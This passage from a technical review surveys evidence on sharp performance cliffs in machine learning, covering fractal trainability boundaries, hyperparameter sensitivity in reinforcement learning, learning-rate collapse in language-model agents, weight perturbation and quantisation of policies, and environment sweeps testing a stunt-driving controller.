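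Sohl-Dickstein's test for convergence was so lenient that a network that had barely improved would pass. According to Torkamandi (2025), in *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, a later extension of the work, Sohl-Dickstein scaled the loss (the network's error) to start at 1 and counted a run as converged if its last 20 losses averaged less than 1.

Sohl-Dickstein then zoomed in on a stretch of the boundary, doubling the magnification about 50 times and training a new grid of networks each time. New detail kept appearing as the scale shrank by a factor of more than ten billion. He found the same in all six conditions he tried, including two other activation functions, a single training example, and a map of the learning rate against the mean of the initial weights. In another condition, each step used a random batch of 16 examples, and he was surprised that this noise did not blur the fine structure.

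A fractal dimension measures how rough such a boundary is. It depends on how many square boxes of side s are needed to cover the boundary. If that number grows as s^(−D) as the boxes shrink, the dimension is D. Halving the side doubles the number for a smooth line (D = 1) and quadruples it for a filled area (D = 2). Sohl-Dickstein's boundaries had dimensions between 1.17 and 1.98.

The boundary's dimension, D, also determines how much precision helps. If an engineer can set the learning rates only to within s, the outcome is uncertain in every box of side s that touches the boundary. The number of these boxes is proportional to s^(−D) and each has area s², so the total uncertain area is proportional to s^(2−D).

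| Dimension | Growth in box count when the side halves | Uncertain area left after a tenfold gain in precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (smooth line) | 2 times | 10% |
| 1.17 | 2.2 times | 15% |
| 1.55 | 2.9 times | 35% |
| 1.98 | 3.9 times | 95% |

At the rough end of this range, setting the learning rate more carefully barely helps. The transition width is also no longer meaningful, because the outcome switches between success and failure many times instead of once.

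Sohl-Dickstein chose the regions by hand, and he notes that some parts of the boundary cannot be fractal. If the first layer's learning rate is close to zero, only the output layer learns, and training reduces to linear regression, whose behaviour has an exact, smooth solution. He also kept the seed fixed in his grids. The fine detail probably differs from seed to seed. If so, the boundary averaged over seeds would look much more like a slope.

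### Larger networks and simpler losses

Torkamandi repeated the exercise with a decoder-only transformer, the type of network behind most large language models. This tiny one, with 95,973 weights, learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. The map's axes were the learning rate of the attention layers and the learning rate of the rest of the network. A run counted as converged if its final losses averaged less than 40% of the starting loss, were at least 0.1 below the early losses and had a variance under 0.01.

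The boundary was rough here too. In one region the dimension stayed between 1.96 and 1.98 as the grid spacing shrank from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹¹. It was about 1.82 in a second region and between 1.54 and 1.58 in a third. A dimension near 2 is weak evidence for a fractal, since a map coloured by independent coin flips would also have edges almost everywhere. The regions with lower dimensions are harder to explain as pure noise. The strict pass mark may also add some roughness, because a run whose loss hovers around 0.4 can switch between pass and fail without diverging.

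A neural network is not even necessary. On the loss x², gradient descent with learning rate s multiplies x by 1 − 2s at every step, so it converges for any s between 0 and 1 and diverges above 1. The boundary is a single point. Liu (2024), in *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity*, added a ripple of height ε and wavelength λ:

f(x) = x² + ε cos(2πx/λ)

With ε = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, the boundary broke into more and more pieces as Liu refined the grid of learning rates, up to 2³² intervals. Liu measured the boundary's dimension as 0.996. Along a single axis, isolated points have dimension 0 and a solid interval has dimension 1.

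The roughness begins when the loss stops being convex, meaning it no longer curves upwards everywhere. The curvature of f is 2 − (4π²ε/λ²) cos(2πx/λ), which first reaches zero when ε/λ² = 1/(2π²), or about 0.051. Liu found that the dimension rose sharply from zero near this value. For a wavelength of 0.1, a ripple only 0.0005 high is enough. According to Liu, a slightly different learning rate puts the next step at a slightly different point, where the rippled loss can have a very different gradient, so the two runs separate. Real networks almost always have non-convex losses.

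A boundary that is rough at fine scales can still look simple at larger ones. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, a 2026 paper on supervised training, fitted a logistic curve to failures, with the logarithms of the training settings as inputs, and used the fit to choose where to sample next. A smooth curve like this can guide a search even if it misses the fine structure.

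None of these results come from reinforcement learning. An agent's policy influences the data it learns from, which gives small differences another way to grow. But agents also train with a lot of randomness, which could blur the boundary between settings. The agent experiments below tested at most a few hundred settings per task, far too few to show whether a boundary is fractal.

### Landscapes that shift during training

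Mohan, Benjamins and colleagues (2023), in *AutoRL Hyperparameter Landscapes*, mapped how the performance of three common algorithms depends on their hyperparameters. They ran DQN, which learns to predict the return that follows each action, on Cartpole, where a cart balances a pole. They used SAC, which rewards the policy for varied actions as well as for the task, to train a one-legged hopper. They used PPO, which limits how far each update can change the policy, to train a simulated two-legged walker. For each algorithm, they chose 128 combinations of values spread across three hyperparameters and trained five seeds with each.

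They divided training into three or four phases. At the end of each phase, they measured every policy, picked the setting that led to the best final results, and started all the next phase's runs from a saved copy of one policy trained with that setting. This gave a separate landscape, or map of return against hyperparameters, for each phase.

The landscapes changed a lot. PPO had one region of high return, and that region moved between phases. For SAC, the range of learning rates that gave nearly the best return widened towards the end of training. DQN's return depended strongly on the discount factor, with a peak near 0.984 in the last phase, but hardly at all on the learning rate, which ranged from 0.0001 to 0.1. So the same hyperparameter can matter a great deal for one algorithm and very little for another. (Some of the movement may reflect the particular policy that each phase started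 from, and not just the stage of training.)

These maps could not have shown a narrow cliff. Spreading 128 points over three dimensions gives about five values per hyperparameter, so neighbouring learning rates differ by a factor of about four. Mohan and colleagues also drew their main surfaces with a statistical model that smooths between the points.

They did find abrupt differences between runs at the same setting. To test whether the returns form one group or several, they fold the distribution around a pivot and check how much its spread shrinks. In the last phase, 61% of SAC settings and 80% of PPO settings gave several groups. (For DQN, the text reports 49% and the table 60%.) At most 16% of settings for any algorithm clearly gave a single group. A smooth surface of average returns can therefore hide a split between runs that work and runs that fail, similar to the two clusters that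 Zhao and colleagues found in networks learning to add.

### What a sensitivity score measures

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a single number for how much an algorithm depends on tuning. They first rescaled the returns on each task so that the 5th percentile of all results became 0 and the 95th became 1. Let Γ(e, h) be the rescaled score of setting h on task e, averaged over runs, and let n be the number of tasks. The sensitivity is

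Φ = (1/n) Σₑ maxₕ Γ(e, h) − maxₕ (1/n) Σₑ Γ(e, h)

The first term is the average score when an engineer tunes the settings separately for each task. The second is the average score when the engineer uses the best single group of settings for every task. Suppose a low learning rate scores 0.9 on walking and 0.5 on swimming, and a high one scores 0.4 and 1.0. Separate tuning averages 0.95, and using either rate for both tasks averages 0.70, so Φ = 0.25.

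Φ does not measure how steeply performance falls. If the low rate scored 1 on both tasks and the high rate scored 0 on both, Φ would be zero because the low rate would be best on both tasks, even though performance might collapse just above that rate.

Adkins and colleagues applied the measure to PPO and six variants that rescale its inputs or learning signals. They tried five values of each of four hyperparameters, which gave 625 combinations, and ran each combination 200 times on each of five simulated robots. No variant both raised performance and lowered sensitivity. Rescaling the advantages, which are estimates of how much better an action was than expected, improved the tuned score but also increased sensitivity (Φ). Rescaling the observations may have reduced sensitivity slightly, but the error bars were too wide to be sure.

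They also counted the fewest hyperparameters an engineer must tune separately for each task to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. For some variants, performance levelled off after three hyperparameters were tuned, but for others it kept rising almost in proportion to the number tuned.

Two design choices limit what we can learn about cliffs from this large dataset. First, neighbouring learning rates on the grid differ by a factor of ten. Second, because some combinations of settings near the edges of the grid diverged, Adkins and colleagues dropped any combination in which more than 10% of runs diverged and left diverged runs out of the averages for the rest. Excluding these runs makes sense for comparing tuned algorithms, but it removes the failures needed to map a boundary.

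### One setting at a time in network defence

McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller experiment that shows training over time more clearly. In *SoK*, their review of deep reinforcement learning in cybersecurity, they trained PPO agents to defend a simulated network of 13 computers against an intruder. They trained 20 agents with a software library's default settings, 20 with a different learning rate, 20 with a different discount factor, and 20 with a different value for PPO's clipping setting, which limits the size of policy updates. Each agent trained for 2.5 million steps.

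Changing a single setting drastically changed the final score. But the agents with the new learning rate or discount factor were still improving when training stopped, whereas the default agents and those with the new clipping value had roughly levelled off. At least part of the final gap could therefore be a difference in learning speed, which longer training might close. The experiment also tested only one alternative value per setting, so it can't distinguish a cliff from a gradual slope.

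Few papers in the field provide even this much. Of the 66 that McFadden and colleagues reviewed, 38 did not examine variation between training runs, and 28 gave no evidence that training had levelled off.

### Learning-rate collapse in language-model agents

Sharper drops in performance have appeared in agents built on language models. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to play Snake from a board drawn in text symbols. For each update, the model played a group of episodes, and training made the choices from above-average episodes more likely. The sweep covered 60 conditions, combining four learning rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, five group sizes between 32 and 512, and three difficulty levels. Each condition was limited to 6,144 episodes, so the number of updates ranged from 192 with groups of 32 to 12 with groups of 512.

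On the easy level with groups of 32, raising the learning rate fivefold from its lowest setting of 10⁻⁶ increased the final return from 0.587 to 0.900, out of a maximum of 1. Doubling the rate again, from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, made returns collapse towards zero, so the cliff lies somewhere between those two values.

Performance changed gradually at low learning rates, so setting the rate too low mostly wastes time, whereas setting it slightly too high can ruin the policy. At 10⁻⁶, the group sizes gave fairly similar results, and training was slow but still worked. When Creus Castanyer and colleagues extended the budget to 25,600 episodes at this rate, groups of 32 reached 0.824 on the easy level and groups of 512 reached 0.585.

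On every difficulty level, runs with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and groups of 512 reached a higher peak return than any run at 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁴, but ended near zero. On the easy level, the return rose to 0.613 and fell to 0.015 within 12 updates. Someone who stopped training at the peak would have chosen this learning rate over 10⁻⁶.

The total distance the weights travelled does not explain the collapse. The optimiser, Adam, changes each weight by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate, so twelve updates at 10⁻⁵ allow less than a sixth of the movement of the 800 updates at 10⁻⁶ in the longer run, which reached 0.824. The size of each update seems to matter more, although the two runs also differed in group size.

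*A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model Web Agent*, a 2026 study of an agent that operates websites, found a more gradual decline. GRPO is a widely used method of the same group-based kind. Before reinforcement learning, the agent had learned from examples and succeeded on about 49% of tasks. No learning rate improved on that. The lowest rates did not change the agent's behaviour, a middle rate lowered its success rate by 15 percentage points, and the highest, 2 × 10⁻⁵, lowered it to zero.

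These collapses depend partly on keeping the learning rate constant. The web-agent experiment also tried raising the rate gradually at the start (warmup) and then lowering it smoothly (a cosine schedule). With these changes, runs at moderate rates dipped and then recovered, but ended no better than the original agent. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports that collapse also occurs when a model trains on agreement among its own answers. It occurs in ordinary training on mathematics problems too. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), a model's reward on such problems peaked near step 200 at a constant learning rate and was almost zero by step 280. A cosine schedule with warmup avoided this. According to the paper, large updates late in training are dangerous because the estimates behind them can become unstable.

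### Losing a skill and never learning it

A low final score can mean that a run learned the task and then collapsed, or that it never learned. The two would look the same on a plot of final return against learning rate, but they need different remedies. An engineer can restore weights saved before a collapse, but this doesn't help if the policy never learned. For the Snake run, restoring those weights would recover a policy with a return of about 0.613, so a plot of each run's best saved policy would show a much smaller cliff than a plot of final policies.

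Preventing collapse does not guarantee learning. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a project that trained a coding agent on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. An early run collapsed, and later runs were stable, but the agent still did not learn.

The length of training also affects where a cliff appears. A run that would collapse at step 280 looks healthy if training stops at step 200, and a slow run can look like a failure if training stops early. A map of training settings therefore needs each run's full learning curve, or at least its peak score, its final score and whether it was still improving.

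### How many runs a map needs

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often small samples lead to a wrong ranking of algorithms. They ran four algorithms on six simple tasks, 250 times at every setting, and treated the resulting ranking on each task as correct. They then drew smaller samples from the same data to simulate 10,000 papers, each of which tuned and ranked the algorithms. The table shows how often these rankings were wrong.

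| Task | 3 runs per setting | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

One reason is that the results of different runs often fall into distinct groups. With DQN's default settings on Cartpole, about 70% of runs had returns around 20, no better than random actions, and about 30% had returns around 250. The true average is about 89, but few runs score near it. With three runs, there is a 34% chance that all are in the low group, which gives a measured average of about 20, and a 22% chance that at least two are in the high group, which gives an average of at least about 173.

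Patterson and colleagues also provide some of the best-sampled evidence of a gradual response. On Puddle World, DQN's runs always split into a poor group and a good group. Lowering the learning rate steadily increased the share of runs in the good group without changing either group's scores.

On Cartpole, the best learning rate depended on the measure of success. Of four values, 2⁻⁹ had the highest average return, 2⁻¹⁰ the best top results, and 2⁻⁷ the fewest catastrophic failures. Mohan and colleagues saw almost no effect of the learning rate with the same algorithm and task, possibly in part because their surfaces show the average of only the middle half of the results, which leaves out the extremes.

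The first section's test for a drop of more than 30 percentage points gives a rough idea of how many runs are needed to locate a cliff, which is a different task from ranking algorithms. Even if every run succeeds at one learning rate and every run fails at the next, the result passes the test only with at least six runs at each rate. If half the runs fail at the second rate, the test requires about 30 runs at each.

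The agent studies balance the number of runs against the spacing of the settings in different ways. The last column shows how high the true collapse rate could be, at 95% confidence, if no run at a setting collapsed.

| Study | Runs per setting | Spacing of learning rates | Highest collapse rate still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creus Castanyer and colleagues | 1 | Factor of 2 near the collapse | 95% |
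| Mohan and colleagues | 5 | Factor of about 4 | 45% |
| McFadden and colleagues | 20 | One alternative value | 14% |
| Adkins and colleagues | 200 | Factor of 10 | 1.5% |

The Snake sweep has the finest spacing but only one run per condition. Its collapses form a convincing pattern because they recur across difficulty levels, but a single run is not enough to estimate the probability of collapse at any one setting. Researchers could run several dozen seeds at a few learning rates between 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ to find out whether all runs fail at nearly the same learning rate or whether the share of failures rises gradually over that range.

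## Experiments that perturb the weights of a trained policy

Researchers can slightly change the weights of one trained policy and see whether it still works, instead of training many policies. This matters in practice because a policy's weights often change after the main training run, through further training, pruning (removing parts of the network) or quantisation (storing its numbers with fewer bits).

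### Drawing a reward surface

A reward surface is a map from a policy's weights to its expected return. Even a small network has hundreds or thousands of weights, so researchers plot only a slice. They start from a checkpoint, a copy of the weights θ saved during training. They choose two directions d₁ and d₂, each a list with one number per weight, and measure the return at

θ + a·d₁ + b·d₂

for a grid of values of a and b. For most tasks, Sullivan and colleagues used a 31 by 31 grid and 200,000 steps of simulation per point, or about 190 million steps per surface.

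The scale of each perturbation direction matters because different weights can produce the same policy. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by 2, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies by 3 computes the same function as one that uses weights of 20 and 0.3. Adding 0.3 to the second weight changes the output by 10% in the first network but doubles it in the second, so the same policy could look robust or fragile depending on its weights.

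Sullivan and colleagues dealt with this through filter normalisation. They drew a random direction and rescaled it separately for each unit of the network, so that the change to the unit's incoming weights was as long as those weights themselves:

d → d · ‖θ‖ / ‖d‖

At a = 0.1, each unit's weights then change by 10% of their length, whichever version of the network they belong to.

Moving the weights in random directions shows how the policy responds to arbitrary changes, but training moves them along an estimate of the policy gradient, the direction in which expected return rises fastest. A random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient. Filter normalisation would destroy the information in the relative sizes of the gradient's components, so Sullivan and colleagues scaled the whole gradient to a length of 1 instead. Distances along the gradient are therefore not directly comparable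 with distances along random directions.

### Cliffs along the gradient

Sullivan and colleagues plotted surfaces for 27 environments: 5 simple control tasks, 10 simulated physics tasks (mostly robots) and 12 Atari games. When the weights were perturbed in random directions, the simple tasks had broad peaks that often filled the plot, while games with rare rewards had flat or spiky surfaces. Some of the spikes may be noise, since the standard error for Montezuma's Revenge averaged 65% of the mean return.

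They then moved the weights along the policy gradient from checkpoints spread over training, measuring the return at 20 points over a distance of 0.4 and at 10 more close to the start. The return often changed much faster than it had in random directions. In almost every environment, some checkpoints had cliffs, where the return held steady or rose briefly and then fell sharply. The gradient gives the slope only at the starting point, so a long enough step can overshoot the peak. Different scaling could explain part of the contrast with random directions, but not the result for a double pendulum, where the return fell much faster along the gradient than in the opposite direction on the same line.

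To find out whether these cliffs affect training, Sullivan and colleagues selected 12 checkpoints with a cliff and 12 without. They trained briefly from each checkpoint with PPO and with A2C, an older method that lacks PPO's limit on how far an update can change the policy. They repeated this ten times per checkpoint and tested the policy over 1,000 episodes before and after training.

A2C reduced return on the cliff checkpoints under all eight combinations of learning rate and amount of data per update, and increased it on the other checkpoints under seven. In one combination, return fell 7.0% on the cliff checkpoints and rose 4.4% on the others. PPO never changed return by more than 0.4% on average.

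The cliffs are therefore more than an artefact of plotting, but the experiment does not show how often they disrupt ordinary training. Sullivan and colleagues picked the cliff checkpoints with the heuristic described in the first section, and they deliberately included settings that would make an update large enough to reach a cliff. The average loss of 7% is far smaller than the 50% drop that defined a cliff, and it could arise if one update in seven halved the return and the rest left it unchanged.

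PPO's advantage is also hard to interpret. It gained almost nothing on the checkpoints without cliffs, so it may just have taken smaller steps. Sullivan and colleagues do not establish which part of PPO was responsible for the advantage.

### The range of outcomes after one update

A line along the gradient shows one possible update, but training algorithms estimate the gradient from random batches of data, so the same weights can be updated in many ways. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) measured the distribution of returns across such updates. They took 600 checkpoints of simulated robots trained with PPO, SAC and TD3, another common algorithm for continuous actions. From each checkpoint they made 1,000 separate single updates, each with a different batch, and ran every resulting policy for up to 1,000 time steps. The policies, the simulator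 and the starting position had no randomness, so any spread in return came from the weights.

An average can hide the risk in such a distribution. If one policy returns 1,000 after every update, and another returns 1,080 after 90% of updates and 280 after the rest, both average 1,000. Rahn and colleagues measured the difference with the left-tail probability, the chance that the return R falls below half its most common value:

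LTP = P(0 ≤ R < ½ · mode)

Policies with similar average returns differed in their left-tail probability, which was close to zero for many but reached roughly 10% for others. In one pair of policies for a one-legged hopper, the riskier policy had a curved gait that was sometimes faster but unstable, while the safer one hopped upright and could be slower.

The failures were also abrupt within an episode. Rahn and colleagues compared successful and failing policies from the same checkpoint. In nearly every pair, the two collected reward at almost the same rate until the failing one suddenly stumbled. A simulated walker then fell, ending the episode. A running robot whose episodes did not end early got stuck, though it sometimes recovered.

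This fits the theory that chaotic motion magnifies tiny weight changes. The fragility does not come only from how reinforcement learning computes its updates. When Rahn and colleagues trained new networks to copy the actions of TD3 policies, the copies were about as likely as the originals to collapse after an update.

Rahn and colleagues moved in a straight line from the weights of one policy to those of another and measured the return along the way. The return often collapsed between policies from different training runs, but almost never between policies from the same run, even when at least 100,000 updates separated them. A straight path could therefore lead from a fragile policy to a stable one from the same run without passing through bad policies.

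Ordinary training does not reliably follow such paths, so Rahn and colleagues added a filter to TD3:

1. Sample many possible updates from the current policy and record the returns they lead to.
2. Make one proposed update, and sample the returns after a further update from there.
3. Compare the average of the worst returns in each sample, a measure called conditional value at risk.
4. Keep the proposed update if the new average is no more than a set tolerance below the old one. Otherwise, restore the previous weights.

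They did not use the left-tail probability itself as the filter because a policy that always performs badly can't get much worse and would score well. After 40 updates, the filter had reduced the left-tail probability more than ordinary TD3 did. Each decision requires many test episodes, so the method suits simulators better than physical robots.

### How far the weights can move

Single updates are tiny, and a policy that survives them may still fail after a larger change. Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, measured how large that change must be. They moved each layer's weights in a random direction by a fraction ε of the length of that layer's weight vector, and recorded the ε at which half the altered copies no longer solved the task.

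Nisioti and colleagues compared PPO with evolution strategies, a method that tests many randomly altered copies of a network and moves its weights towards the copies that score best. Across 13 settings with simple control and navigation tasks, policies trained with evolution strategies tolerated weight changes 3.9 times as large as PPO policies did, at the median. The advantage shrank from 4.6 times when a quarter of the perturbed copies failed to 2.2 times when 90% did. This suggests that the more tolerant policies start to fail at larger weight changes, but that their failure rate then rises more steeply in relative terms.

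Making a policy tolerant of weight changes can also lower its performance. On a simulated running robot, PPO reached higher returns than evolution strategies. Nisioti and colleagues attribute this to narrow peaks in the return, which PPO can climb with gradient steps but evolution strategies smooth away by averaging over copies of the policy with altered weights.

Because training does not move weights in random directions, Nisioti and colleagues tested whether PPO tolerates larger weight changes along the path that training on the next task had taken. The median tolerance was the same as in random directions. This seems to conflict with the steep gradient directions that Sullivan and colleagues found, but the experiments differ in two ways. Nisioti and colleagues used the net movement over a whole task instead of the gradient at one point, and they gave the random moves the same size in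 every layer as the real one.

### Pruning and reduced precision

Engineers often compress a large policy before deployment. In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-weight language model on two text-based tasks, household chores in ALFWorld and online shopping in WebShop. They then removed the least important channels (internal units) from the frozen policy. The table shows average success over three seeds.

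| Channels removed | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.6% | 57.0% |
| 5% | 83.8% | 49.9% |
| 10% | 72.4% | 30.1% |
| 15% | 59.6% | 6.3% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 2.3% |

In this sweep, success on WebShop falls from 90% to 10% of its original level as the share of removed channels rises from about 4% to 16%, an interval that covers more than half the range tested. This looks more like a steep slope than the "sharp performance cliffs" that Wang and colleagues describe in the reward surfaces of these policies. Random noise in the channels also caused a fairly gradual decline.

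Individual attempts could still fail completely. In one shopping task, a policy stored at 6 bits per weight found the right product, then clicked the same size option 12 times in a row and never bought it. In a household task, a policy with added noise often left out the required tags around each action, so the environment ignored otherwise sensible commands.

Wang and colleagues also tried adding noise during training. Adding the same amount to every channel gave mixed results, and adding less to the sensitive channels generally worked better. The second method raised WebShop success at 6 bits from 45.2% to 55.7%, but at 4 bits success was below 10% with or without it.

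Quantisation has produced sharper drops in robot policies. In *VLAQuantBench*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested four models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions. They reduced the precision of the weights and, in some tests, of the activations, the signals that pass between layers. The table gives success rates on long manipulation tasks in simulation, with 190 or 200 episodes per entry.

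| Model | Original | 4-bit weights | 3-bit weights | 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations | 4-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 94.5% | 96.5% | 0% |
| π0 | 48.5% | 41.0% | 40.0% | 41.0% | 31.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 88.5% | 8.0% | 76.0% | 0% |
| X-VLA | 97.9% | 95.8% | 94.7% | 96.8% | 0% |

OpenVLA-OFT's fall in success from 88.5% to 8.0% is a strong candidate for a cliff, since going from 4 bits to 3 only about doubles the size of each rounding step. The collapses in the last column are weaker evidence of a cliff, because going from 8-bit to 4-bit activations makes the steps about 18 times as large, and success could fall gradually over that range.

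The cliff in OpenVLA-OFT depended on a single output layer of 28,672 weights. When Xu and colleagues kept that layer at its original precision and left the other 441 layers at 3 bits, the success rate returned almost to normal.

Testing layers separately would not always find such weak points. In π0.5, reducing the precision of two groups of layers lowered success by 1.0 and 5.5 percentage points separately, but by 97.5 points together. Reducing the precision of more layers could also raise success, which was 7.0% with 126 layers of the model's action-producing part at 4 bits and 70.5% with all 167. These failures disappeared when Xu and colleagues used two recorded episodes to calibrate the rounding.

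The average number of bits per weight does not by itself determine how well a rounded policy performs. *ActQuant* (2026) compared two ways of rounding a robot policy to an average of 2.5 bits per weight. One version completed 38 of 50 episodes and the other completed 6. The size of the error in the actions does not reliably predict success either. In *LoopQ* (2026), three rounding methods had the same success rate although their errors on fixed observations differed by a factor of about 20.

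A policy's errors affect what it observes next. Engineers usually choose the rounding scale from a sample of recorded observations, but according to *Quantizing in the Loop* (2026), a 2-bit policy drifts into situations that this sample misses. Choosing the scale from situations that the 2-bit policy itself encounters improved success without retraining.

Training at low precision from the start differs from perturbing a trained policy's weights, because the policy can adapt to the low precision. In *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* (2025), small robot controllers trained this way lost performance mainly when their inputs were quantized too coarsely or, on some tasks, when the network used only 2-bit precision.

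### Further training and changed environments

A left-tail probability of 10% means that one further training update in ten would at least halve the policy's return, so an engineer should save the current weights and test each new version before using it. A good average return over recent checkpoints is not enough, because the robot will run only one of them.

To learn a new task without losing the old one, a policy needs nearby weights that solve both. A policy can tolerate weight changes on the old task and still have no such weights nearby. Nisioti and colleagues measured the share of altered copies that solved both tasks, and methods with a larger share generally achieved a better balance between learning and forgetting.

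Researchers disagree more about whether the same tolerance protects a policy when its environment changes. Lee and Yoon (2025) argue that it does in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They modified PPO so that each update used the gradient at nearby weights chosen to lower the return, which favours flat regions of the reward surface. On three simulated robots, policies trained this way usually lost less return when the body became heavier or the floor more slippery. With 20% more body mass, the walker's return fell from 4,957 to 782 under ordinary PPO but did not fall under the modified version.

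Their theorem covers disturbances to the policy's actions, but they offer only an informal argument for changes in physics. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the disturbance a flat policy tolerates, so it does not guarantee that the policy will tolerate any minimum amount.

The measured flatness does not closely match the effect of friction. On the running robot, the modified method reduced the surface's largest curvature by a factor of 55, but a 12% cut in friction barely affected either policy. On the hopper, it reduced the curvature by a factor of only 1.6, yet it halved the loss from the same cut in friction. The modified policies also earned more reward under normal conditions, so they may have been better in ways unrelated to flatness.

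Wang and colleagues found that an ALFWorld policy that coped well with new tasks was fragile to changes in its weights. The unmodified policy succeeded on 89.1% of tasks similar to its training and 86.1% of less familiar ones. Removing 20% of its channels cut these figures to 36.2% and 47.5%.

A policy can also fail sharply when the environment changes, even if small changes to its weights barely affect its reward. Suppose the four-legged robot has learned to walk on dry floors, and small changes to its policy's weights alter its speed slightly without making it fall. The reward surface on a dry floor is then nearly flat. If all of these gaits slip when the friction coefficient drops below 0.3, the policy still has a cliff there, and no experiment that changes only the weights on a dry floor can find it.

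## Environment sweeps of robot and vehicle controllers

To find a cliff like that one, engineers have to hold the weights fixed and change the floor. A full sweep extends this to every condition they expect to matter, in five steps:

1. Freeze the policy, including any settings that decide when it switches from one action to another.
2. List the physical ways the task can go wrong, and choose environment parameters that could bring each one about.
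3. Write a pass criterion that does not reuse the training reward.
4. Run every combination of the chosen values, ideally many times each.
5. Plot the success rate against each parameter and against pairs of parameters.

The second and third steps help testers catch failures they would miss by reusing the conditions and reward from training. If a robot trained only on level floors, a sweep over friction will not reveal that it falls on slopes. If its reward counted only distance covered, its return will look good even when it is damaging its motors.

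### The cost of a full grid

The number of grid points is the product of the number of levels for each parameter, so 8 parameters with 10 levels each make 100 million points. With 20-second episodes, one run at each point takes 63 years of simulated time, and 100 runs at each take about 6,300 years. A thousand simulators, each running ten times faster than real time, would need more than seven months to complete the 100 runs at every point.

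Engineers can shrink a sweep by leaving out combinations. With 8 parameters at 10 levels each, varying one parameter at a time around normal conditions takes 73 points, and adding every pair brings the total to 2,341. But a one-at-a-time sweep misses any failure that needs two changes at once, and a pairwise sweep misses any that needs three. Engineers can also keep all the combinations and use fewer levels. Three levels per parameter make 6,561 points, though the gaps between levels may then be wider than the cliff.

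### A stunt-driving policy under 1,152 conditions

Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, ran a complete grid of tests on a policy for the J-turn, in which a car reverses, spins through 180 degrees and drives on in the direction it was already moving. The policy, G-Maneuver, sets a schedule of five phases in advance, with a fixed command for each phase and rules for moving to the next. The two most important rules use a reverse-speed threshold, at which the car stops accelerating backwards and starts to turn, and a heading threshold, at which it starts to counter-steer. The developers had tuned the schedule on dry asphalt, always from the same starting state, and reported a success rate of 90.11%.

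Chandra Shekar and colleagues chose the test parameters by starting from the car's goal, a full reversal, and its limits on tyre grip, spin rate and roll. For each, they asked how the turn could go wrong, which measurement would reveal the failure, which control decision would cause it, and which condition would make that decision more likely.

| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Weather (friction coefficient) | Clear (0.9), cloudy (0.9), fog (0.85), rain (0.6) |
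| Wait before the turn | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 s |
| Reverse-speed threshold | 6, 10, 14, 18 m/s |
| Heading threshold | 75°, 90°, 105° |
| Time of day | Day, night |
| Running time after the turn | 0, 5, 10 s |

The last two parameters should make no difference to the turn. They were there to check the test set-up.

The training objective had penalised the final heading error, collisions and jerky motion, so a car still sliding at the end could score well. The new pass criterion required the car to turn to within 10 degrees of 180 while the policy was in control. Over the last half-second, the car also had to spin at no more than 20 degrees per second and point no more than 15 degrees away from its direction of travel.

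The policy completed the turn in 215 of the 1,152 simulated trials (18.7%), and 195 of them (16.9% of all trials) also met the second requirement, so that requirement explains very little of the gap between 90.11% and 16.9%. The car turned too little in 666 trials, including 299 in which it turned less than 30 degrees, and it turned too far in the other 271.

The two thresholds interacted strongly. At a reverse speed of 10 m/s, between 37.5% and 56.2% of trials passed at every heading threshold, and more passed when counter-steering began later. At 6 m/s, 43.8% passed with a heading threshold of 75 degrees and none with 90 or 105. At 14 and 18 m/s, the policy passed only with 75 degrees, in 12.5% and 2.1% of trials respectively. Varying the heading threshold only at 10 m/s would therefore lead to the opposite conclusion about when to counter-steer from varying it only at 6 m/s.

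The wait before the turn had an even clearer effect. No trial passed after a wait of 0.5 seconds, whatever the weather, while 17.0% to 27.1% passed after longer waits. Chandra Shekar and colleagues think the car was probably still settling on its suspension after the simulator placed it on the road. A real car does not appear on the road half a second before a manoeuvre, so this failure may be due more to how the simulator starts a trial than to the driving.

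Rain had little effect on the pass rate, which was 22.6% in rain and 20.1% in clear or cloudy weather, even though friction was lower in rain. The pass rate in fog was only 4.9%, but the fog trials also began with the car moving at 0.49 m/s, so the effect of fog cannot be separated from that of initial speed in this grid.

### A looser score and the opposite ranking

The simulation software's built-in score measured the change in heading over the whole run, including the time after the policy had handed back control, and allowed an error of 25 degrees. It also counted any trial in which the simulator recorded a collision as a failure.

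A total of 156 trials passed on the built-in score and 195 met the stricter criterion, but the two gave different results for 191 trials. Only 80 of the 156 also met the stricter criterion. Most of the other 76 had not completed the turn under the policy's control. Another 115 trials met the stricter criterion but failed on the built-in score, 73 of them only because the simulator had recorded collisions while resetting the scene.

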